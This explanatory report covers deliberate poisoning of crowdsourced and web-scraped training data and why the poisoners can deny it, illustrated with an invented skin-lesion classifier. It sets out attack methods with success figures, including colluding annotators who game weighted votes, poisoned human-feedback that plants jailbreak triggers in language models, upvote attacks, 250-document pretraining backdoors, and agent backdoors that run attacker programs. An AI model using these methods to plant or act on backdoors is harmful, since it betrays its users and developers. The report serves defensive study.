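# Deliberate Poisoning of Submitted Training Data and the Problem of Repudiation

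## How submitted data becomes training data, and how it goes wrong

To train a machine-learning model, a developer gathers a large collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, documents, or conversations that users have rated. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Much of this material comes from outsiders, including paid annotators, customers, volunteer editors, and people who run websites. Data poisoning means submitting or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers devised one against a system that generated detection signatures for computer worms.

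Deliberate poisoning is also hard to prove. The damage may appear months after the bad examples arrived, and the sender can then deny sending them, claim that someone changed them afterwards, or admit sending them but deny intending harm. Security engineers use "repudiation" to mean denying responsibility for an action, whether or not the denial is true.

In this report, a record is one submitted unit, such as a labelled image, a document or a rating. The uploader is the person, organisation or program that submits it. The platform collects records, and the trainer trains a model on them. The platform and the trainer may be the same company.

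An invented example will also recur. A company wants software that recognises skin cancer from a photograph, so it opens a website where 2,000 account-holders upload pictures of skin lesions and label each one themselves. Account 1187 sends 300 of the pictures. The company trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and releases it, and doctors later notice that it misses one kind of melanoma. The general arrangement is realistic. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) describes SCIN, a real dataset of skin-condition images that its makers gathered from people using web search.

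### The path of a record

The uploader has almost complete control of the first step. The holder of account 1187 chooses what to photograph and which label to attach. The platform designs the upload form and decides what to record about the sender, perhaps an email address, the time and a network address.

The platform is responsible for checking submissions. Its software can test the file format, reject duplicates and flag labels that look odd beside the rest, and a dermatologist might review a sample. The platform then stores the data that passed, usually on systems that its own staff and some suppliers can access. The trainer selects records from the store for the training set, often resizing or cropping images, and runs the training algorithm. Finally, somebody deploys the model, for instance in a clinic's app, where it processes new photographs. Some operators feed users' corrections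 into the next round of training. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model.

An attacker does not have to be the uploader. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, lists the places where someone can tamper with data: at the supplier, in transit, in storage, and at the point of entry, where one person might run many fake accounts. It adds that an insider could carry out several of these attacks. For example, an employee with access to the database could change the label on a photograph after the account-holder sends it, so the training set may not match the original submission.

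Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, told Microsoft's engineers to assume that attackers had already compromised both the training data and its provider, and to ask whether they could trace a problem back to the moment it entered the dataset. A team can easily lose that ability without noticing. Training uses the picture and the label but not the account number, so a team that exports only what training requires will leave the sender's identity behind in another database, if anyone kept it at all.

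### Five channels, and what the platform knows in each

How much there is to keep depends on how the record came in.

**Paid labelling and rating.** A company that pays people to label images or compare answers holds at least an account and a payment destination for each worker. It can also compare each worker's answers with those of others on the same task. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, advise developers to accept data only from verified members and to watch for outliers that keep coming from a small group of participants, though they concede that this may not separate an attack from natural drift in the data. When labelling is subcontracted, the trainer knows less about the workers. OWASP describes a supply chain in which a vendor trains a model on data that came from one source and was labelled by a second vendor. The trainer in such a chain may know the labelling firm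 but none of its workers.

**Feedback buttons in products.** The platform usually knows who submitted the feedback, because the user is a logged-in customer, but it may deliberately discard that information. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. For commercial products, Anthropic also removes the link to the customer's ID, and it may train models on the submitted chats. Removing these links is sensible for privacy, but it also removes information an investigator would want if the feedback turned out to be malicious.

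Anyone can open an account on a public repository or wiki and contribute, often under a pseudonym. A wiki's revision history ties every edit to an account name or some other identifier, but trainers normally work from a copy of the text, which can still contain a bad edit after the wiki has been corrected. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average. Yet Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the official snapshot procedure visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. The bad version would then stay in the snapshot even after a moderator fixed the live page.

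**Web pages that crawlers collect.** Crawlers collect published pages without anyone knowingly submitting them. The platform has only a page's address and the time its program fetched the page. The address is weak evidence of who supplied the content, because a domain can change hands. Some large image datasets, including LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses with captions, and each trainer downloads the pictures later. If a domain name expires before the download, a stranger can buy it and serve different pictures from the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way for $60. The original publisher and the attacker would share the same address. Ordinary crawls are even harder to check because, as NSA points out, they have no trusted curator to spot a malicious edit and no original version to compare against.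 NSA suggests relying on agreement among sources instead, for example by trusting a caption only when it appears with the same image on many different websites.

**Collaborative training on secret data.** Hospitals or banks may want to train a model together without showing one another their records. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to the participants, who train it on their own data and return the updated models for the server to combine. In another design, which *UTrace* (2024) and *SafeNet* (2022) both study, each data owner splits its records into mathematical shares and distributes them among several servers. The servers can train a model together by computing on the shares, without learning more about the records than the result reveals. In this channel, the platform knows who the participants are but cannot read what they contributed, which is roughly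 the reverse of its position with a crawled page. *SafeNet* considers an adversary who controls some of the data owners. These "poisoned owners" do not interfere with the computation after submitting their shares, so monitoring for protocol violations would not expose them.

The skin-lesion company falls somewhere between the first and third channels. It has accounts and upload times and can read every record, but it holds no bank details because it has never paid anyone.

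### Low-quality, deceptive and poisoned records

A record is low-quality if it fails the standard of the task for any reason, and deceptive if somebody made it to pass as something it is not. Many records are both, as when the user of account 1187 knowingly labels a melanoma as a harmless mole.

Low quality and deceit can occur separately. An uploader who mistakenly labels a melanoma as a mole has submitted a low-quality record without trying to deceive anyone. Someone else can write a fluent, well-organised article with accurate references and one false claim, and publish it hoping that a language model will absorb the claim. The article would pass any check on grammar, length, formatting or readability, and would probably score better than most honest web pages. For this reason, OWASP warns that standard data-quality checks are insufficient. These checks are designed to catch mistakes,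 and a malicious record need not look like one.

Poisoning also requires an intent to change the model. A paid annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers as his own work has submitted deceptive records, but he isn't poisoning the data, because he wants to finish early and does not care what the model learns. The same text can therefore be poison or an accident, depending on who wrote it and why. OWASP makes this distinction. It counts a false fact that somebody planted on the internet as an attack, but treats one that got there by accident as a data problem outside the scope of security. The training algorithm has no access to intent, so two identical false sentences will have the same effect on the model.

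In large numbers, though, deliberate errors tend to do more harm than careless ones. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a great deal of random noise in their labels, but that tiny amounts of adversarial noise can produce specific mistakes (as little as 0.001% of an uncurated dataset, in some experiments). Random errors mostly cancel out, while an attacker's errors all push the model toward the same mistake. If the 300 photographs from account 1187 contained thirty slips scattered over every kind of lesion, the classifier would hardly change. But thirty melanomas of a single kind, all labelled "mole", could teach it to misclassify that kind. That pattern still does not prove malice, since an uploader who sincerely believes that this kind of lesion is harmless would make the same mistake every time.

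### What an attack can aim at

The broadest aim is to make the model worse in general. The usual method is label flipping, in which the attacker submits examples with wrong labels. NIST notes that this may require a large percentage of bad records. An early attack on spam filters needed a smaller share. The attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and filters trained on it learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Attacks that make a model worse in general are usually noticed because they lower its accuracy on standard tests.

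A targeted attack changes how a model handles particular inputs without changing the rest of its behaviour. Marshall and colleagues give the example of someone who submits antivirus software to a malware detector's training data as if it were malware, so that the detector will block it on customers' machines. The target can also be a class of similar inputs, which NIST calls a subpopulation. The number of bad records an attacker needs grows with the size of the class, so attacking a rare class takes relatively few.

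If someone did sabotage the skin-lesion classifier, they most likely used targeted poisoning. Suppose the melanoma in question appears in one of every hundred test photographs. A classifier that misses every case loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, and a company that looks only at the overall figure may well release it. NIST describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against", and cites a proof that some subpopulation attacks have no general defence.

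A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *UTrace* describes it as the most commonly studied form of poisoning. In the first published version, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them as a category they had chosen. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that category, while still classifying normal images correctly. In the melanoma example, the trigger might be a coloured sticker beside the lesion. Testers rarely find a backdoor by chance, because they test with normal cases and nobody can identify one by reading the model's parameters. But a backdoor requires more of the attacker, who has to get the trigger into the input as well as the training data. The doctors' complaint fits a backdoor poorly, because the classifier misses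 the melanoma in ordinary photographs and nobody has reported a mark that those photographs share.

Sources use different terms for the same attacks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses "untargeted" or "availability" attack for what *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) calls an "indiscriminate" attack and OWASP's guide calls "sabotage". OWASP also uses "targeted" to mean "backdoor", while *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* and NIST distinguish the two.

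An attacker can pursue any of these aims with correct labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the label alone and alters the content, often too slightly for a person to see. One technique, feature collision, starts with a photograph of a real mole labeled "mole". The attacker adjusts the pixels until the model's internal representation of the picture is very close to that of a particular melanoma. Training on the altered picture then teaches the model to label anything with a similar representation "mole", including the melanoma. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more bad records than backdoors with false labels, but they suit a common situation in which the uploader supplies the content and someone else labels it. For example, anyone can send a file to a service that collects suspected malware, and antivirus tools then label it.

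*SAGE* (2026) observes that clean-label attacks survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. These attacks also make it harder to accuse a submitter. If account 1187 had used one, the company could show all 300 photographs to a panel of dermatologists, and the panel would agree with every label.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography come up in nearly every proposal for keeping track of records. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. If the company hashes each photograph on arrival and keeps the list of hashes safe, it can recompute them later to check whether any photograph has changed.

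Hashes would also stop the trick with expired domains, since a downloader can discard any image whose hash differs from the one in the list. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted it. However, innocent changes such as resizing or re-encoding an image alter the hash too, so the check rejects some harmless images. It also can't detect an image that was already bad when its hash was recorded.

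A digital signature is a value that software computes from a file and the signer's private key, which stays secret. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that the private key produced this signature for exactly this file. The NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset and asks anyone who later revises the data to sign the revision.

If the company had required uploaders to sign their submissions, each signature would have needed to cover both the photograph and its label. Otherwise, an employee could have changed the label without invalidating the signature. With both covered, the company could have shown that account 1187's key was used to sign that photograph of a melanoma with the label "mole". It would still have had to establish who was using the key and whether that person knew the label was wrong.

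## Corrupting labels, ratings and feedback

The skin-lesion company let each uploader label his own photographs, so a false label from account 1187 could go straight into the training set. Platforms that want better labels often ask several people the same question and combine the answers. Crowdsourcing researchers call these people workers, whether or not they are paid. A worker is also an uploader, but he submits only an answer about material someone else supplied, and a single wrong answer gives an investigator very little to examine.

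### Majority votes and weighted votes

Suppose the company now shows every photograph to five account-holders, who each choose "mole" or "melanoma", and uses the majority answer as the label. This corrects occasional mistakes, but it gives careless and careful workers equal weight. *RobustFed* (2021), a paper on collaborative training, notes that majority voting works well when every worker answers every question, but fails in the more common case where answers are sparse and some workers are unreliable.

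The alternative is to estimate how reliable each worker is and weight the votes accordingly. A platform can mix in questions whose answers it already knows. If a worker gets a fraction p of them right, the natural weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A worker who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of 1.39. One who guesses at random between two answers has a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so a vote for "mole" from that worker counts as evidence of melanoma. The platform adds up the weights for each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. This gives the most probable answer if both answers are equally common, each worker is equally accurate on both, and the workers make their mistakes independently.

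Check questions cost money, since an expert has to answer them first. The Dawid–Skene model estimates reliability from the workers' answers alone. It assigns each worker two unknown numbers, here the chance that she recognises a melanoma and the chance that she recognises a mole. The algorithm guesses these numbers and calculates how probable each label is. It then compares every worker's answers with the probable labels, revises her two numbers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A worker who constantly contradicts everyone else gets a low reliability estimate and has hardly any influence on the final labels.

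*RobustFed* cites two experimental comparisons of such methods. Probabilistic models of this family did best on yes-or-no questions in most ordinary settings. Under attack, they and neural networks were generally more robust than the other methods. But both comparisons only rank methods against one another, and even the best method can still reward someone who chooses carefully when to lie.

### Honest answers as cover

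Suppose the holders of accounts 1187 and 1402 are working together. They answer 90% of the check questions correctly, while the three honest workers who see the same photographs manage 80%. The colluders label everything as well as they can, except for one kind of melanoma, which they both call a mole. On those photographs, the totals are:

- for "mole", from the two colluders: 2 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 2 × 2.20 = 4.39 (the individual weights are rounded);
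- for "melanoma", from the three honest workers: 3 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 3 × 1.39 = 4.16.

The pair wins even though all three honest workers recognised the melanoma. The colluders' votes contribute odds of 9 × 9 = 81 for "mole" against the honest workers' 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the platform would consider "mole" about 56% likely. Under plain majority vote, the colluders would have needed at least one honest worker to make a mistake, which happens on about 49% of photographs if the honest workers err independently. The weights, meant to protect the company from bad workers, here raise the colluders' success rate from about half of the photographs they choose to all of them.

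The pair wins only narrowly. They need to score above 8/9, or 89%, on the check questions, and a fourth honest worker would defeat them unless they raised their scores above 94%. The more serious problem is that the formula assumes workers answer independently, so it treats two matching lies as separate observations even though a single decision produced both (and a single person may hold both accounts). If the company knew this and counted the pair once, their 2.20 would lose to any two honest workers.

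A colluder's score depends only on check questions, so lying about chosen photographs need not lower it. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, showed that workers who pool information can recognise these questions because a platform has a limited stock of them. A saboteur could use this knowledge to answer the check questions honestly and lie elsewhere. The workers in the experiment did nothing malicious with it. They spent longer on the flagged questions without neglecting the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose.

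The Dawid–Skene model uses no check questions that colluders could recognise, but they can still mislead it by overturning a label. The algorithm treats the overturned label as probably true, so it counts the colluders' answer as correct and lowers its estimate of the honest workers' accuracy.

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. A program searches for the set of answers that overturns the most labels while keeping the malicious workers' estimated reliability high. The malicious workers lie on items whose labels they can change and agree with everyone else on the rest. The researchers tested the attack on three sets of real answers, in which workers had judged whether 2,134 smiles were genuine, whether 8,315 pairs of product descriptions matched, and whether 1,000 tweets were positive about a company.

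When 27% of the workers were malicious, they changed nearly half of the smile labels. Workers who always contradicted the consensus, or answered at random, had very little effect. Two malicious workers alongside 64 honest ones changed more than 10% of the smile labels by giving 250 answers each, fewer than the average honest worker gave. At most about 2% of the tweet labels were changed. Each tweet had twenty honest answers, compared with roughly eight for each smile, so probably fewer tweet labels were close enough to change. These figures overstate what a less informed attacker could do, because they assume the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest answer. With knowledge of only 30% of the items, the attack still beat the cruder strategies, but by less.

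The malicious workers finished with higher reliability scores than the honest ones. If the skin-lesion company looked up account 1187 after the doctors complained, the account might appear to belong to one of its best workers. The account holder could cite that score in his defence, and the honest workers who had disagreed with him would look less reliable than they were.

### Ratings on a numerical scale

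Many tasks call for a number, such as a star rating or a temperature. Truth discovery methods estimate the correct values and the workers' reliability together. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked two of these methods in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*. In the first, CRH, the platform takes a weighted average of the answers to each item. It then sets each worker's weight to the logarithm of the ratio of all workers' total squared error to that worker's own, and repeats the two steps. The second, the Gaussian truth model, represents each worker's reliability by a variance, which is larger for less reliable workers.

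The attacker in this study adds fake workers and picks target items. His program runs the platform's aggregation method on a trial set of fake answers, works out which direction would push the targeted averages further from their original values, adjusts the fake answers, and runs the aggregation again. Every fake answer stays between the lowest and highest honest answers to the same item, so an outlier filter would not remove it. When the attack seems unlikely to move a target, the fake workers answer that item like the majority, which leads the aggregation method to give their answers more weight on the remaining targets.

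The researchers used one synthetic dataset, with 500 workers and 4,000 items, and two real ones. In the Emotion dataset, 38 workers had rated the strength of emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. The Weather dataset held nearly 937,000 temperature forecasts for American cities. With fake workers at 10% of the total, the average error on the targeted texts in Emotion reached 93.69 under CRH. This error is a squared distance, equivalent to a shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. By the study's formula, the attack used four fake workers alongside the 38 real ones, and one fake rating alongside ten genuine ones on each targeted text.

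Random answers from the same number of fake workers moved the averages only slightly. The optimised attack again gave malicious workers better reliability scores than honest ones, this time with 20% of workers malicious. The attack was less effective when the attacker could see only some of the honest ratings, though it still beat simpler strategies in most cases.

A worker in this sense can also be a program that reports data from somebody's computer. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) studies a security model that learns which events are normal from counts submitted by 247 computers. An attacker who controlled one computer could make a suspicious event look ordinary to the rest by overstating how often it occurred. In favourable cases this took a few hundred or a few thousand invented events, while the average computer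 reported about 91,000 a day. One honest computer reported 5.6 million, a quarter of the total, so a platform that treated heavy reporting as a sign of tampering would have flagged that computer rather than the attacker's.

### Human preferences and reward models

Developers use ratings to teach language models how to behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices so that it can give any reply a score r. Training adjusts the scores until 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) approximates the chance that a person would prefer reply A to reply B. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

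A false choice can therefore affect replies that no human rated. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a malicious annotator could exploit this to plant a backdoor. The annotator writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger word to them, and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. He hopes that the finished model will refuse harmful requests as usual but obey any that contain the trigger. The researchers simulated this attack by altering a public dataset of human preferences and using it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

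The smaller reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, it scored the safer reply above the harmful one in 73% of test pairs. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the training data (212 conversations), this fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger but stayed at about 74% for prompts without it.

The finished language model was much harder to corrupt. During the final stage of training, the annotator can neither choose what the model writes nor score it himself. The backdoor emerged only when about 5% of the dataset was poisoned, or some 2,100 conversations, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer ran the final stage twice, or if the attacker targeted only one harmful topic. The other conditions of the experiment favored the attacker, since Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that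 the developer used the same prompts in both stages.

Such an annotator would be hard to identify by reading his work, because developers collect harmful prompts on purpose, to teach the model to refuse them, and honest annotators often disagree about which reply is better. The repeated trigger word would be a more useful clue than his choices.

Later researchers turned to direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. When the developer uses a dataset collected beforehand, an attacker may only be able to reverse some of the choices. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses that case mathematically for a simplified class of models. It points out that a reversed choice affects the model less directly than a false numerical reward would, and that the attacker cannot write new pairs. An attacker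 who can add pairs has more freedom but may need many of them, according to a 2025 proof cited in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

### Planting false knowledge with upvotes

Any user, not just a contracted annotator, can rate a model's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use these ratings to get sentences of his own into the training data, even though the model writes the replies. He asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one or downvotes the true one. If the developer later trains on this feedback, the model becomes more likely to repeat the false statement, even to people who never mention a random choice.

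The attacker wants the model's random choice to produce the false sentence about half the time, because the attacker can't upvote a sentence the model never writes, and upvoting one it always writes would teach it little. GPT-5 produced the false option in 43% of trials, but the researchers used that model only to test the prompting and did not train it.

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, trained on 2,000 feedback records, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted replies more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The false claims were about an invented animal called a "wag". On a multiple-choice question about what a wag was, the model picked the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question he wanted the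 model to get wrong. An attacker with direct access to the training data achieved 97%. The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

With invented financial news, the model's preference for the false headline rose from 34% to 80.7%. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%.

The attack was far weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 records, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. Insecure programming was the exception. After training on 200 poisoned records, the model skipped a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier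 to shift a model toward something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

They also repeated the experiment with DPO and describe the effect as comparable, but the numbers are much lower, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The vulnerability may well extend to other training methods, but its strength seems to depend heavily on the method. It is uncertain how many votes it would take to change a commercial assistant, because all the feedback was simulated, the trained models were small, and a commercial developer may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't inspect.

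Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr had leaned towards share mattering more, because two passes through a dataset that was 3% poisoned worked less well than one pass through a dataset that was 5% poisoned. The two experiments varied different things. Rando and Tramèr repeated the same poisoned prompts, while Hillel and colleagues added ordinary feedback, most of which had nothing to do with the false claim and so did not contradict it. For example, ten thousand ratings of recipes and cover letters would not counter a hundred votes about a stock index. In the five-worker scheme, honest answers can contradict false ones because they concern the same photograph. Feedback buttons rarely provide this overlap, since each user usually rates a private conversation.

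The attacker in this scenario has an unusually good excuse, because the model wrote the false sentence and he only pressed a button, perhaps by mistake or because he liked the answer. The best evidence against him would be his prompts, which repeatedly asked for a random choice between the same two statements. A platform that keeps only the reply and the vote will not have that evidence, and one that has removed the user's ID, as Anthropic does, could not link the prompts to him.

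### Defences and the attackers they assume

Ordinary reliability weights assume that unreliable workers are unreliable everywhere. Fang and colleagues proposed two defences against workers who choose where to lie.

Their first, the median of weighted averages, sorts the answers to each item from lowest to highest, splits them into a few groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. A malicious worker who pushes a rating upward mostly affects the top group's average, which has little effect on the median. The platform doesn't need to know about an attack, but the malicious workers must be few. With 30% of workers malicious, the squared error on the Weather data was still 14.57, equivalent to an error of nearly four degrees.

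The second defence measures how much the results would change if a given worker were removed, and removes the workers with the most influence. It reduced the error further in the experiments, but it assumes that the platform knows it is under attack, what the attacker wants and how many workers are malicious. A company that had received a puzzling complaint from doctors would know none of this for certain. If it overestimated the number of malicious workers, it would remove honest ones, and a dermatologist who often corrected the crowd might be among the first removed.

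Simple checks can stop some cruder attacks on reported data. Kirichenko and colleagues tried an attack that relied on negative event counts, which never occur in genuine reports, so the platform could reject them automatically. For subtler attacks, they suggest monitoring how far the model's thresholds move at each retraining. This would have caught one of their larger manipulations, but the effects of a smaller one resembled ordinary changes in the data.

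For preference data, Rando and Tramèr mention having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the replies. An annotator who planted a trigger would then not control the ranking, unless the two colluded. Other defences change the training calculation. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, earlier methods for datasets collected in advance dealt with random noise or with shifts in the kind of data, while its own method covers an attacker who can reverse a limited number of choices. That description fits a dishonest annotator who receives ready-made pairs or an employee who edits the stored answers, but not the user in *LLM Hypnosis*, who creates new records through his own prompts.

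A developer can also do without outside ratings for part of the training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking the solution to a mathematical problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) observes that an attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt. The method works only where a rule can measure the quality of an answer, which is seldom possible for tact or tone. The protection also depends on the developer controlling the computers that generate the answers. The same paper cites an attack on a decentralised version of GRPO in which untrusted participants supplied the answers.

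## Planting documents and examples that change a model

Annotators and users who press feedback buttons mostly judge material from other sources. Someone who uploads whole documents, or photographs with their labels, can choose both a cue and the response that the model learns to attach to it. Controlling both is enough to create a backdoor, and recent experiments suggest that doing so may take very few records.

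### Why a rare trigger works

Suppose that thirty of the photographs from account 1187 showed a melanoma with a green sticker beside it, all labelled "mole". If nobody else used green stickers, the sticker would predict "mole" in every training photograph that contained one. Adding 100,000 honest photographs without stickers would not change that. But adding 270 honest, correctly labelled photographs of melanomas with green stickers would cut the share of sticker photographs labelled "mole" from 100% to 10%, and training would no longer associate the sticker with "mole". Honest data about the same cue protects the classifier, so an attacker picks a cue that hardly anyone uses.

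Text works in much the same way. Developers usually build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. In post-training, which includes the preference methods described earlier, developers turn the result into a useful assistant. A common phrase such as "the patient was" occurs so often in pretraining data, and is followed by so many different words, that a few planted documents barely affect what the model predicts after it. But if the planted documents contain a string of characters that occurs nowhere else, all the model's examples of what follows that string come from the attacker.

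The attacker still needs more than one or two examples, because each training step changes the model only slightly.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe these attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controlled. In earlier pretraining experiments, they assumed 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. If the attacker always needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, since few people could plant that much text.

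Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random gibberish after the trigger. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

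A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

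The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That made up a very different share of each model's training data:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

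The largest model processed more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers gave a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. Packing many of these examples into a single training step made them less effective, so Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps with poisoned examples to learn the trigger.

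The other experiment concerned fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a chosen dataset. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Hillel and colleagues had found much the same with upvotes, where the extra feedback was also unrelated to the false claim.

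### Limits and later results

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, which suggests that some backdoors would not survive. They also left open whether a more complicated behaviour would take more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that writing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic itself said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

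A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous effect would survive further training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that issue commands on a user's computer.

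The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the largest model issued the malicious command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. These are averages of three runs that varied widely (from 24% to 84% for the middle model). A rare string hidden in surrounding text was much less effective, at 10.5% even for the largest model. On a standard set of prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command, and their general test scores stayed within a point of a clean model's.

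But the main experiment used about half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced this to 2,500, the rare string worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study. So a similar amount of planted text reliably produced gibberish in one experiment and very rarely produced a malicious command in the other. The harder behaviour, the clean post-training or the different documents could explain the difference. Because the researchers kept the total amount of data fixed, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, so the experiment does not show which of the two matters.

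The effect of model size is also uncertain. Attacks grew stronger with size in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of fine-tuning tests on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, found that every size was vulnerable and that there was no consistent trend with size.

For some kinds of poisoning, the poisoned share of the dataset does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, in answers to ordinary questions. Without a trigger, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A likely reason is that, when no trigger sets the poisoned examples apart, ordinary examples pull the model back towards its usual answers.

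The effect of the thirty mislabelled melanoma photographs without stickers would probably also depend on how many correctly labelled photographs of the same kind of melanoma the company had. It might have thousands for a common kind and perhaps fewer than thirty for a rare one.

Even without a trigger, poisoning can require only a tiny share of the training data if few documents discuss the subject. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a dataset's tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to make harmful medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

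### Getting planted content into a web dataset

Souly and colleagues could put their documents directly into the training data, but an outside attacker first has to get a trainer to collect them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this without guessing which pages a crawler would visit. An attacker can buy expired domains or edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot.

The researchers call the trick with expired domains split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address. The attacker keeps the domain, so he does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset. To find out how many domains were available, the researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed.

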